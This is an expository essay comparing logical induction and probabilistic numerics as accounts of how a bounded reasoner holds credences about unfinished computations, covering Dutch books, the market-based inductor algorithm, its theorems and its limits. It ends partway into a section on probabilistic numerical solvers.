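# Logical induction and probabilistic numerics as models of bounded credence

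## Being uncertain about what a computation will return

Logical induction and probabilistic numerics are two mathematical accounts of how a reasoner with limited computing power can hold degrees of belief about a calculation it has not finished. Logical induction, the more recent, assigns a probability to each statement in a formal language, such as "this program returns 0". Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016). Probabilistic numerics belongs to statistics and to numerical mathematics, the study of algorithms for tasks such as approximating integrals and solving equations. *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations* (Hennig, Osborne and Girolami, 2015) gathered the field's results and argued that such algorithms should return a measure of uncertainty along with the answer. That idea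 seems to go back to Henri Poincaré in the 19th century.

A person can know all the rules of arithmetic and still have no idea how a long calculation will come out. Standard probability theory handles doubt about dice and weather very well, but it cannot represent this kind of doubt. Logical induction and probabilistic numerics both address this gap.

### An unknown input and an unfinished program

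Garrabrant and colleagues ask the reader to picture a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An onlooker who knows exactly which program the computer runs may still be unsure of the output because a coin toss she did not see determined the input. Thinking will not help her; she has to look at the coin. Or she may know everything about the set-up and still be unsure, because the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd or even and she has not done the calculation. She can then find the answer by thinking for longer or letting the machine run, without any new observation of the world.

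Doubt about the digit is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a fact that logic or a known program already determines, whereas doubt about the coin is empirical uncertainty. A bounded reasoner, meaning one with limited time and computing power, always has some logical uncertainty.

Andrew Critch, who wrote *Logical Induction* with Garrabrant and three others, illustrated the difference with numbers in a set of slides. The probability that a ten-sided die shows a 7 is 10% after a minute, a day or an eternity of thought. The probability that the tenth digit of the square root of 10 is a 7 also starts at 10%, but it falls to 1% after a day and to 0% with unlimited thought, because the digit is not a 7. Critch's third case mixes the two. Given a snapshot of the die, the probability of a 7 rises from 10% to 15% to 16% over the same periods, because the picture contains evidence that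 takes time to extract.

Hennig and colleagues argue that probability theory does not depend on randomness. It also covers uncertainty that comes purely from missing information, so a person who has not finished solving a system of linear equations can hold a probability distribution over the solution even if every coefficient is known. Mathematicians behave as if this were right. The mathematician Qiaochu Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that most people would give each of the ten possible values of pi's 10^100th digit a probability of about 1/10, though the digit is fixed and nobody has proved that pi's digits are evenly spread. Asked whether some very large number N is prime, a mathematician who has not yet tried dividing it by anything will give a probability of about 1 in ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a number near 10^100, that is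 roughly 1 in 230. Yuan also notes that mathematicians in 2016 had beliefs about how likely the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of the primes, was to be true, although they had no proof.

Partial progress also changes these opinions, which is harder to account for. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Zhang's bound does not prove the conjecture. Bayes' theorem, the usual rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, can't determine how much their confidence should have changed, because it assumes that the logical relations between statements are already known.

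### Credence, coherence and calibration

A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who is 80% confident of something and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. It often helps to read a credence as a price. For the philosopher Alan Hajek, a credence of one half in heads corresponds to putting a value of 50 cents on a bet that pays $1 on heads, and being equally willing to buy or sell the bet at that price.

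A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair at a person's own credences but together lose her money for certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the simplest case, in which a person has a credence of 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation. She will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. A bookmaker who sells her both tickets collects $1.02 and pays out $1 whether the statement is true or false. If her credences were both 0.4, the bookmaker would instead buy both tickets from her for 80 cents and collect $1.

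A set of credences is coherent if it agrees with the laws of probability, given the logical relations between the statements. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, define this for statements in a formal theory. Write P(A) for the credence in A. Coherence then has two main conditions:

- if the theory proves A, then P(A) = 1;
- if the theory proves that A and B cannot both be true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

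The person in the bookmaker's shop broke these rules. A statement and its negation exclude each other, and "one or the other" is provable, so her two credences should have added up to 1. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti independently used Dutch books to defend the laws of probability in general. A reasoner who breaks these laws is open to a sure loss.

Calibration is distinct from coherence, and a reasoner can have either without the other. A reasoner is well calibrated if about a fraction p of the claims it gives probability p turn out to be true. Suppose a gambler has a credence of 0.9 in heads and 0.1 in tails for every toss of a fair coin. These credences are coherent, since they add up to 1 and no bookmaker can build a Dutch book out of them, but they are badly calibrated. The reverse case is the one that matters here. Someone who gives each of the first million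 digits of pi a 10% chance of being a 7, without calculating any of them, is incoherent about every digit but almost perfectly calibrated, since very nearly a tenth of those digits are 7s.

### Why coherence requires logical omniscience

The trouble comes from a rule that looks harmless. Suppose A implies B. Then B can be true in two ways, together with A or without it, and the laws of probability make the credence in B the sum of the two:

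P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B and not A).

If A implies B, then "A and B" is equivalent to A, so P(B) equals P(A) plus P(B and not A). That last term cannot be negative, so P(A) ≤ P(B). For example, owning a spaniel implies owning a dog, so nobody should be more confident that a neighbour owns a spaniel than that she owns a dog.

Garrabrant and colleagues apply the rule to the digit. Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and B be "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". If the digit is a 7, then B is a theorem of arithmetic. Every statement implies a theorem, so A implies B, and by the rule a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of B as of A. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applies to "the digit is not a 7", so the credence in B must be 0. In neither case can a coherent reasoner have a credence of 10% in B.

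This applies to any program that finishes, not just one that computes digits of pi, because the list of steps the program went through is itself a proof of what it returned. So, as *Inductive Coherence* explains, a coherent reasoner must give probability 1 to the correct output of every computation that finishes. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the standard name for this property, logical omniscience, which means knowing all the consequences of one's beliefs. A coherent reasoner can still be uncertain about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, but claims about particular digits of pi are not among them. Yuan describes this remaining uncertainty as uncertainty about which of the many structures that satisfy the axioms of arithmetic is the true system of natural numbers.

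The betting argument leads to the same conclusion. The philosopher Ellery Eells observed in 1990 that a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the customer lacks to guarantee a profit. A bookmaker who has computed the digit and found that it is not a 7 can sell a ticket on 7 for 10 cents and keep the money in every possible circumstance. Demski and Garrabrant picture logic as a tree growing out of the axioms, and anyone who has explored a branch that a reasoner has not can make a Dutch book against that reasoner.

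Coherence gives a bounded reasoner very little guidance, even if we treat it, as some philosophers do, as an ideal that real thinkers fall short of. Credences of 0.1 and 0.9 that a distant digit is a 7 are both incoherent, but 0.1 is plainly more sensible, and a theory of good reasoning should be able to explain why.

The problem also affects reasoning about the physical world. Testing a scientific hypothesis with Bayes' theorem requires knowing how probable the hypothesis makes each observation. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that knows the true laws of physics and the exact starting state of its universe, but can work out what follows from them only very roughly. The agent has no empirical doubt about what kind of world it lives in, but it doesn't know most of what will happen there.

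### Early responses

The statistician I. J. Good recognised the difficulty by 1950 and proposed a weaker condition than coherence for limited reasoners. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage asked for an extension of probability theory that would account for the effort of thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues also trace the principle behind the 10% figure to Savage. Under this principle, a reasoner with no better basis for judgement should give a claim a probability equal to the rate at which similar claims are true. Also in 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested that a reasoner should have to satisfy P(A) ≤ P(B) only once it has proved that A implies B, and that the Dutch book test should be relaxed to match.

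Hacking's move removes the contradiction but does not specify what the credences should be before the proof arrives, which is when a reasoner needs them. For a program prg, a reasoner could be certain of both "prg(7) = 0" and "prg(7) = 1" until the program finished, and then correct itself. Requiring only that credences become coherent eventually, after unlimited thought, allows the same behaviour. Both requirements are therefore too weak to be useful in practice. One of the motivating examples in *Inductive Coherence* is a reasoner that wants to know which of two algorithms will be faster on a particular set of data without taking the time to run both, so a sensible credence that arrives after both have run is of no use to it.

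Logical induction keeps the Dutch book test and limits the bookmakers, counting only betting strategies that a computer can work out reasonably fast.

The wider philosophical debate continues. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a player who misses a checkmate although she knows how every piece on the board can move. She has all the information but has not put it together. Schwarz complains that discussions of logical omniscience often ignore how agents store and retrieve what they know, and that without a model of this the failure remains unexplained. Logical induction and probabilistic numerics have the narrower aim of specifying what a reasoner should believe at a given stage of its computing. They do not address how someone like the chess player overlooks something.

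### A small integral

The integral of x² from 0 to 1 will serve as the example for comparing the models. It is the area under the curve y = x² between x = 0 and x = 1, and its exact value is 1/3, which anyone who has taken a calculus course can check in one line. The reasoner in the example doesn't know calculus. It can only choose a few values of x and compute x² for each.

Suppose the reasoner computes the function at 0, 1/2 and 1, and gets 0, 1/4 and 1. Joining the three points with straight lines and taking the area underneath gives 0.375, which is too high by 1/24. With five evenly spaced points, the same method gives about 0.344. The estimates are approaching 1/3, but the reasoner does not know that. How confident should it be, after three evaluations, that the answer lies between 0.3 and 0.4?

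The three values alone do not constrain the integral. Add any multiple of sin²(2πx) to x² and the new function still passes through all three points, because the added term is zero at 0, 1/2 and 1. Its integral can be any number, depending on the multiple. To narrow the range, the reasoner has to assume something about the function. If it assumes that the function never decreases, the integral must lie between 0.125 and 0.625. Stronger assumptions would narrow the range further, at the risk of being wrong. Probabilistic numerics expresses such assumptions as a probability distribution over possible functions.

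This setup is slightly artificial, because the reasoner has the formula x² but uses it only to produce values, which throws away information that a cleverer reasoner would exploit. The restriction is more natural for harder functions. Hennig and colleagues use exp(−sin²(3x) − x²), which a computer can evaluate at any point in nanoseconds but whose integral has no simple formula. An exact answer would in principle take infinitely many function values, and an algorithm can use only finitely many. The integral is still a fixed number determined by the formula, so uncertainty about it is logical uncertainty, like uncertainty about a digit of pi.

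Researchers in the two fields knew their work was related. *Inductive Coherence* opens by citing Hennig and colleagues, who also worked on assigning probabilities to computations too demanding to run. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues call their approach similar in spirit to probabilistic numerics but different in scope. They describe probabilistic numerics as giving probabilistic answers to individual numerical questions, while logical induction assigns probabilities to every query in a formal language. So a probabilistic numerical method, or solver, would return a distribution over the value of the integral. A logical inductor would assign a separate probability to "the integral is greater than 0.3", "the integral is greater than 0.34", and every other sentence its language can express, including sentences about its own probabilities.

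Whether that difference in scope helps or hurts, and by how much, depends on three points. The first is what each model guarantees after a finite amount of work, such as three evaluations of x², rather than in the long run. The second is coherence between related answers. The credence that the integral exceeds 0.3 should be at least as high as the credence that it exceeds 0.34, and the estimates for the two halves of the interval should add up to the estimate for the whole. The third is calibration, which is whether intervals that a model gives a 90% chance of containing the answer contain it about 90% of the time.

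## The case for logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a weakened Dutch book test, which a reasoner fails only if some reasonably fast betting strategy can make unlimited money from her while risking a limited amount. The case for logical induction is that a computer program can pass this test, and that any reasoner who passes it has most of the properties that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted from a bounded reasoner since at least 1950.

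### A market in sentences

We can picture a reasoner with a spreadsheet that has a row for every sentence of a formal language and a column for every day. On day n she fills column n with prices between 0 and 1. A price of 0.75 means that she will buy or sell, for 75 cents that day, a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A market is the full sequence of columns, if a program can compute it.

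The spreadsheet separates what the reasoner believes from what she could work out. Most people know that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count to find out whether a written string of sixteen or seventeen ones joined by plus signs is even. Until they have counted, that belief is not in the spreadsheet.

New information comes from a deductive process, a program that outputs a finite list of sentences each day and never retracts one. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. A community of mathematicians who add machine-checked proofs to a shared database would also count as a deductive process. The process is slow, and the reasoner aims to predict which sentences it will output.

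*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a simple market that paid out a dollar whenever the process proved a sentence would only predict provability. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, both it and its negation would be worth nothing, so their prices would add up to 0 instead of 1. The paper calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty, partly because it avoids this problem.

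The solution is to value shares using possible worlds. A world labels every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if its labels respect the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", and if it labels true every sentence the process has output so far. This consistency is shallow, since "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" can both be true in a plausible world until the process outputs a sentence that connects them. But a program can check it for any finite set of sentences, whereas no program can check full logical consistency.

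Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but prove neither A nor B. Someone buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the process outputs "A or B", at least one is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. The buyer is at least $5 ahead, even though the process will never prove either sentence.

### What counts as exploiting the market

A trader is a rule that produces buy and sell orders each day from the history of prices, including that day's prices. One simple trader compares the prices of A and "not not A". If A is 3 cents cheaper, it buys 0.03 shares of A and sells 0.03 shares of "not not A", and it trades more if the gap is wider. The size of every order must vary continuously with the prices. So a trader cannot buy one share whenever the price is under 50 cents and sell one otherwise, though it can shift from buying to selling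 over a very narrow band around 50 cents.

Only efficient traders matter, meaning those whose strategy for day n takes a number of steps to compute that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time mainly for mathematical convenience. A stricter limit would give a less capable inductor that runs faster.

On any day, a trader's cash and shares have a value in each plausible world. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over every day and every world plausible on that day, are bounded below but not above.

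Suppose a market offers "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Say the process first outputs the sentence on day 10. On day 9 the trader has spent $4.50 and owns nine shares. The process has not yet ruled out worlds in which the sentence is false, and in those worlds the trader is down $4.50. On day 10 the trader owns ten shares that cost $5 and are worth $10 in every plausible world. It gains another 50 cents each day after that. The trader exploits the market because its net worth never drops below minus $4.50 and grows without limit.

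A market is a logical inductor for a given deductive process if no efficient trader exploits it. This criterion allows large errors, since a trader may win a million dollars from a logical inductor as long as the trader's total winnings stay bounded. The criterion alone therefore guarantees nothing about the market's prices on any particular day.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Building such a market involves a circular dependency. The traders use today's prices to decide what to buy, and the algorithm has to set those prices so that the traders gain almost nothing from their decisions.

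The algorithm begins by listing the traders. No program can determine in general which other programs run in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n it runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program outputs a valid strategy in time, the trader uses that strategy for the day. Otherwise the trader does nothing. The list therefore includes every efficient trader and no inefficient ones.

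Some of these traders bet recklessly, and their combined losses could be unlimited. The algorithm therefore makes copies of each trader, capping the first copy's losses at $1, the second's at $2, and so on. Each copy trades exactly like the original until a trade could push its losses past the cap in some plausible world, and the algorithm then shrinks that trade to fit. If a trader exploits the market, its losses have a limit, so at least one of its copies has a high enough cap to trade exactly as it does.

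All the copies then go into one combined trader, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the trading firm. The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars gets the weight 1/2^(k+b), and trader k joins on day k. Since a copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars, the firm can lose at most the sum of b/2^(k+b) over all k and b, which is $2. Suppose the fifth trader exploits the market and never needs more than $3 to do it. The firm receives 1/256 of that trader's winnings, and 1/256 of an unlimited amount is still unlimited. So if any efficient trader exploits the market, the firm does too, and the algorithm only has to defeat the firm.

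The algorithm defeats the firm by choosing prices at which the firm has no profitable trade. Suppose that, for a single sentence, the firm wants to buy 3 − 5p shares at price p, where a negative number means selling. At 40 cents it wants to buy one share, and at 80 cents it wants to sell one. The algorithm sets the price at 60 cents, where the firm does not want to trade. If the firm instead bought one share below 60 cents and sold one at 60 cents or above, its demand would jump from one to minus one, and it would trade at every price. The continuity rule prevents such jumps. If the firm wants to buy at every price, the algorithm sets the price at $1, where a buyer cannot profit whether the sentence is true or false. If the firm wants to sell at every price, the algorithm sets the price at $0.

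When there are many sentences, the demand for one may depend on the prices of the others, so the algorithm can't set the prices one at a time. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which states that any continuous map from a solid cube into itself, in any number of dimensions, leaves at least one point where it was. A list of prices for m sentences is a point in an m-dimensional cube with sides running from 0 to 1. The map adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, treating both as plain numbers, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. At a point that the map does not move, the firm buys a sentence only if its price is $1 and sells only if its price is $0, so neither trade can make money in any world.

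Brouwer's theorem doesn't locate the fixed point, and its coordinates may be irrational. So the algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one at which the firm gains no more than 1/2^n dollars on day n in any world. The search ends because, by continuity, fractions close enough to the fixed point meet this limit. The firm therefore gains at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and $1 in total. The firm does not exploit the market, so no efficient trader does.

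Simulating a market is one way to meet the criterion, and conversely, the prices of every logical inductor are the prices of some market in which all the efficient traders take part. This holds even if the inductor doesn't work by running a market. The corresponding market contains the traders with their budgets, plus one further trader who takes the opposite side of everything they do, so buying and selling balance at exactly the inductor's prices. The extra trader loses whatever the others gain, and since none of them can exploit the prices, those gains have a limit and a finite budget is enough to cover them.

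### Getting ahead of the proofs

The provability induction theorem best shows what a reasoner gains by satisfying the criterion. It applies to any sequence of theorems A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on that a program can write out quickly, even if the proofs are very long. If the deductive process needs 1 day to prove the first theorem and ten times longer for each one after that, a reasoner who waited for proofs would accept the tenth on day one billion. By provability induction, a logical inductor's price for Aₙ on day n gets arbitrarily close to 1 as n grows.

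The proof builds a trader. If the theorem were wrong, there would be some margin, say 5 cents, such that the price of Aₙ on day n was below 95 cents for infinitely many n. The trader waits for such a day, buys one share, and does nothing more until the process has proved that sentence and every plausible world values the share at $1. Then it waits for the next such day. It never has more than one unsettled share, so it can never be more than $1 down, and it gains at least 5 cents a round for infinitely many rounds. It would exploit the market, which contradicts the assumption that the market is a logical inductor. (The full proof replaces the sharp cut-off at 95 cents with a gradual one, to keep the trader continuous.)

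Garrabrant and colleagues apply this theorem to a program prg that is very slow and always returns 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms cannot prove this in general. For each particular n, running the program to the end provides a proof of the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2". Writing the sentence down is quick, however slow the program is, so a logical inductor comes to believe each of these sentences by day n, long before the run finishes. Hacking's relaxed Dutch book test allowed any credence during that wait. Logical induction constrains the credence, although the theorem gives no day by which it must be close to 1.

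The paper compares this to the relationship between the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced formulas without proofs, and Hardy checked them slowly and rigorously. After enough of the formulas had turned out right, Hardy could reasonably have trusted a new one before checking it.

The result does not depend on checking the nth sentence on day n. A program that can quickly write out the whole sequence can also write out only the even-numbered sentences, or only those at square positions, and provability induction applies to those sequences too. A logical inductor therefore learns to believe two of the theorems a day, or n² of them by day n, or any other polynomial number.

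By a similar theorem, if a fast method generates programs that all eventually halt, a logical inductor learns to assign a probability near 1 to each of them halting, however long they take. If the programs never halt and the axioms cannot prove this, the inductor never becomes certain that they run forever. But it learns to assign a probability near 0 to the claim that the nth program halts within f(n) steps, for any computable function f. This doesn't contradict Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide in general whether others halt, because the inductor only has to get patterns right eventually.

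*Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey written to recruit mathematicians, describes a use for such credences. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and two FairBots do cooperate with each other. But a version that searches only for proofs up to a certain length can only find a proof or fail to find one. Levine suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need something between these two results, and that the price of "the opponent cooperates" provides it while the search for a proof continues.

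### Digits of pi at 10 cents

Provability induction covers sequences in which every sentence is a theorem. Sentences of the form "this digit of pi is a 7" are sometimes true and sometimes false, with no obvious pattern. For these, the aim is to show that a logical inductor arrives at a probability of 10% and stays there until it can make a better estimate.

The example needs digits of pi that are too far along to compute. Garrabrant and colleagues use positions given by the Ackermann function, which begins 3, 7, 61 and then jumps to a number far too long to write out. Each sentence "digit number Ack(n,n) of pi is a 7" is still short and easy to produce. The nth digit would not work, because a program can compute it in time polynomial in n, so efficient traders would know it by day n.

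No digit of pi is random to a reasoner with unlimited computing power, so the theorem must define randomness relative to computing power. A sequence of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if no efficient method can pick out an infinite subsequence whose long-run fraction of true sentences differs from p. The method may use the market's prices, provided it depends on them continuously. The theorem states that, for such a sequence, a logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n tends to p.

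Suppose the market kept returning to 8 cents or less for "this digit is a 7". A trader could buy a share on each of those days. Choosing days when the price is low is itself an efficient method of selection, so by assumption about a tenth of the sentences it buys are true. A thousand shares cost at most $80 and are worth about $100 once the digits are known. If the trader limits how many unsettled shares it holds, it can repeat this forever with limited risk. If the price were too high, a trader could profit in the same way by selling.

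The theorem is conditional on these digits of pi being pseudorandom, which nobody has proved. If a fast method of predicting them exists, some trader on the list uses it, and the prices have to follow that method instead. The price is 10% because no efficient trader can improve on it, not because somebody wrote that default into the algorithm. Deriving the price this way meets Savage's principle about similar claims better than simply assuming 10% would. Each price eventually moves to 0 or 1, when the process reaches that digit.

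A stronger version of the theorem covers sequences in which the frequency of true sentences never stabilizes. For example, sentences could come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where every sentence in a block is true if a certain remote digit of pi is even and false if it is odd. The share of true sentences swings forever because each block outweighs everything before it. A logical inductor still learns to price each new sentence at about 50 cents, provided the digits are hard to predict. The proof considers only traders who bet slowly enough to find out how earlier blocks turned out.

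### A belief about the integral

A logical inductor prices sentences, and the integral of x² from 0 to 1 is a number. To get from one to the other, Garrabrant and colleagues choose a whole number k and take the prices of the sentences "the integral exceeds i/k" for i = 0, 1, …, k − 1. The average of those k prices is the inductor's expected value for the integral:

E(X) = (1/k) × [P(X > 0) + P(X > 1/k) + … + P(X > (k − 1)/k)].

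With k = 4 and some invented prices, it might look like this:

| Sentence | Price | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| The integral exceeds 0 | 0.98 | true |
| The integral exceeds 1/4 | 0.64 | true |
| The integral exceeds 1/2 | 0.22 | false |
| The integral exceeds 3/4 | 0.08 | false |

The prices add up to 1.92, so the expected value is 0.48. The second and third prices imply a credence of 0.42 that the integral lies between 1/4 and 1/2. A trader may derive that x² never exceeds x between 0 and 1, and that the integral of x over that interval is 1/2. It will then sell "the integral exceeds 1/2" at 22 cents, which will tend to lower the price.

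The expected value of 0.48 is well above the true answer of 1/3, mostly because the grid is coarse. Even with correct prices of 1, 1, 0 and 0 on the four questions, the expected value would be 0.5, which is 1/3 rounded up to the next quarter. With k = 100 and correct prices, the formula gives 0.34. The algorithm uses k = n on day n, so this error shrinks over time.

An average of prices always stays between 0 and 1, even when the prices are inconsistent with one another. This is not true if we instead price the four sentences "the integral lies in this quarter", multiply each price by the lower end of its quarter, and add. An inductor's early prices may not reflect the fact that only one of the four sentences can be true. If all four had a price of 0.9, the sum would be 0.9 × (0 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75) = 1.35, an impossible value for a quantity between 0 and 1.

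Unlike a reasoner who evaluates the function at 0, 1/2 and 1, a logical inductor does not choose where to evaluate anything. It receives theorems in whatever order the deductive process outputs them, so "the square of 1/2 is 1/4" may arrive before or after something more useful. But it can use the function's formula as well as its values. For example, the integrals of x, x², x³ and so on from 0 to 1 are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. A program can easily write out the sentences "the integral of xⁿ from 0 to 1 is 1/(n + 1)", so provability induction applies, and the inductor learns the rule from cases even if the proofs arrive slowly. Most of its guarantees likewise concern a sequence of related quantities, with one to estimate each day. For a single integral, the only guarantee is that its belief will eventually settle on the right answer.

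### Beliefs about its own beliefs

The language of arithmetic can describe programs, and a logical inductor's prices come from a program, so some of the sentences it prices are about its own prices. This makes paradox possible. Consider the sentence "my price on day n is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true, each share is worth $1, and buyers gain more than 50 cents a share. If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, each share is worth nothing, and sellers gain at least 50 cents a share.

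Continuity solves this problem too. No trader can react to an arbitrarily small difference in price, so the traders stop moving the price at some point extremely close to 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for a sequence of such sentences with any threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, the price on day n tends to p. With a threshold of 80 cents, the price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on, and to such a trader it looks 80% likely to be just below. They compare this to a friend with a high-precision brain scanner asking how confident you are that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability under 80%. Becoming more confident in the claim makes it false and doubting it more makes it true, so your credence has to hover around 80%.

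The inductor's knowledge of itself is more straightforward for ordinary sentences. Suppose a program can write out a series of claims such as "on day n, the price of Aₙ is between 0.6 and 0.7". A logical inductor learns to give these claims prices near 1 when they are true and near 0 when they are false, except when the price of Aₙ is very close to 0.6 or 0.7.

It also learns to trust what it will believe later. Its price for a sentence today comes to equal the price it expects to have on a chosen future day, so it never settles into believing that a claim is unlikely while expecting to find it likely tomorrow. There is a conditional version as well, which in rough form is

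E_now(A | P_later(A) > p) ≥ p, approximately.

Such a reasoner in effect expects to change its mind only for good reasons. Even if it now thinks A improbable, its probability for A, conditional on its one day being more than 95% sure of A, is at least about 95%.

The theorem uses a blurred threshold instead of a sharp one because of another paradox. Let A be the sentence "the price of A on that later day will be below 0.5". If the later price is 0.5 or more, A is false, so a sensible reasoner supposing such a price should treat A as false instead of deferring to the later price. A logical inductor does this, and it generally defers to its future beliefs except when they are bound to be wrong.

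Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic can still gain partial confidence in the theory's consistency by induction. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor comes to believe by day n that no proof of a contradiction has f(n) symbols or fewer. Its credence that there is no such proof of any length stays strictly between 0 and 1, because the axioms do not settle that claim.

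### One criterion and a dozen properties

Before 2016 it wasn't clear what would count as a solution to logical uncertainty. Researchers drew up lists of properties that a good reasoner should have, and Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen of them from the literature. They designed their algorithm to be computable and to be impossible to Dutch book in practice, and ten of the other properties followed. These include coherence in the limit, calibration in a suitable long-run sense, sensible statistical guesses, knowledge of its own beliefs and trust in its future ones. This is the main argument for the logical induction criterion. The older Dutch book argument persuaded people partly because it derived all of probability theory from one simple demand, and the criterion does something similar for a reasoner with limited computing power.

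Another of the ten is that a reasoner should not become certain of anything without proof. Suppose the price of a sentence sank towards 0 although the axioms cannot refute it. A trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on a share when the price fell below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it fell below 25, and so on without running out. Since nothing refutes the sentence, some plausible world always makes it true, and in that world the trader owns an unlimited number of shares worth $1 each. The price must therefore stay above some positive level. This allows the inductor to take on new axioms, because conditioning its prices on a sentence that the old axioms leave open gives a logical inductor for the enlarged theory.

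Almost all the proofs work by describing a trader that would profit from a particular defect in the prices. The properties therefore have a common explanation, since a logical inductor must eventually lose any defect that an efficient program can detect and bet on repeatedly. That seems to be a strength of the approach. Solomonoff induction, an older and uncomputable ideal of prediction, averages the forecasts of all possible programs, and each program has to forecast everything. A trader can specialise, for example by only comparing the prices of sentences with those of their negations, and can correct the market on that point without forecasting anything else. The method also does not depend on arithmetic. If the deductive process reported the colours of pixels from a camera, the same algorithm would learn patterns in the pictures.

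One weakness of the argument is that it assumes classical logic, so it does not show why a bounded reasoner should obey classical probability. Plausible worlds obey the classical rules for "and", "or" and "not" by definition, which is why the prices of A and not-A come to add up to $1. An earlier draft of the theory had the same effect through a trading rule that let anyone who owned a share of A and a share of not-A exchange the pair for $1. Sam Eisenstat has worked out an unpublished version based on intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every sentence is either true or false. In that version the two prices need not add up to $1, though they do once we condition on "A or not A".

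One can also start with a market in arbitrary goods, each priced between $0 and $1, and ask what logic the trading follows. Implication then corresponds to a swap that cannot lose money. Anyone with a certificate that pays $1 if tomorrow has a cloudy morning and rain should be willing to exchange it for one that pays $1 if tomorrow has rain. Negation corresponds to selling a good short, which means promising to supply it later. The seller sets aside $1 to cover the promise, leaving a position worth $1 minus the price of the good. This matches the rule for negation in Jan Łukasiewicz's many-valued logic. The market therefore supports some logic, but not obviously classical logic. This does little to weaken provability induction, where the trader needs only that a share in a proved sentence be worth $1.

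Logical inductors also lack some of the seventeen properties, in one case unavoidably. The philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner who has seen every instance of a general claim come out true should approach certainty in the claim. No computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit. Logical induction gives up Gaifman's condition, so an inductor never approaches certainty in a general claim that is true in every instance but cannot be proved. The paper leaves open whether an inductor gives sensible answers about what would follow if a known theorem were false, and whether it gives a new theory proper credit for explaining facts already known.

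### An algorithm that cannot be pointed at a question

Garrabrant and colleagues' most serious admissions concern efficiency. They call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Each day it has to run a growing list of traders and then search for suitable prices by trying one list of fractions after another. Even if it considered only whole numbers of cents, ten sentences would give it about 10^20 price lists to try, and it would have to test each one against up to 1,024 combinations of true and false. The theorems describe what happens in the long run but don't specify how long that takes.

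The other problem is that the algorithm has no way to prioritize questions, which a faster computer would not fix. A person who needs to know whether a bridge will hold can work on that and ignore the distribution of the primes. A logical inductor works through its traders and theorems in a fixed order, and that order determines how quickly its prices improve for the sentences that matter to somebody. The paper concedes that logical induction does not provide the account of the effort of thinking that Savage asked for.

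A larger system could in principle treat the inductor as one tool among several and decide when running it for another day is worth the computation, but nobody has worked out how it would decide. Such a system still could not choose what the inductor works on. Someone who wanted to know by this evening whether the integral of x² lies between 0.3 and 0.4 could start the algorithm, wait, and look at the prices of two sentences, but could not tell it to compute the square of 1/2 first.

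## The case for probabilistic numerical methods

A probabilistic numerical method, or solver, works only on the particular integral it is given, whereas a logical inductor cannot be directed at a particular integral. The solver starts from a probability distribution over the possible answers, computes a few values of the function, and returns a narrower distribution. Its supporters argue that this is what a reasoner with only one evening needs, because it provides a credence whenever the evening ends, along with the assumptions behind it.

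### The four parts of a solver

In lecture slides, Sullivan (2018) defines a solver by a prior, some information, the posterior distribution that comes from conditioning the prior on that information, and a quantity of interest. When the solver integrates x² from 0 to 1, the prior is a distribution over whole functions on that interval. A prior on the integral alone would not be enough, because it would not link the value at 1/2 to the area under the curve. The information is a list of function values. A computer calculates these exactly, apart from rounding, so conditioning discards every function that misses any of the points and keeps the relative weights of the rest. The quantity of interest is the integral, so the solver returns the distribution of the remaining functions' integrals.

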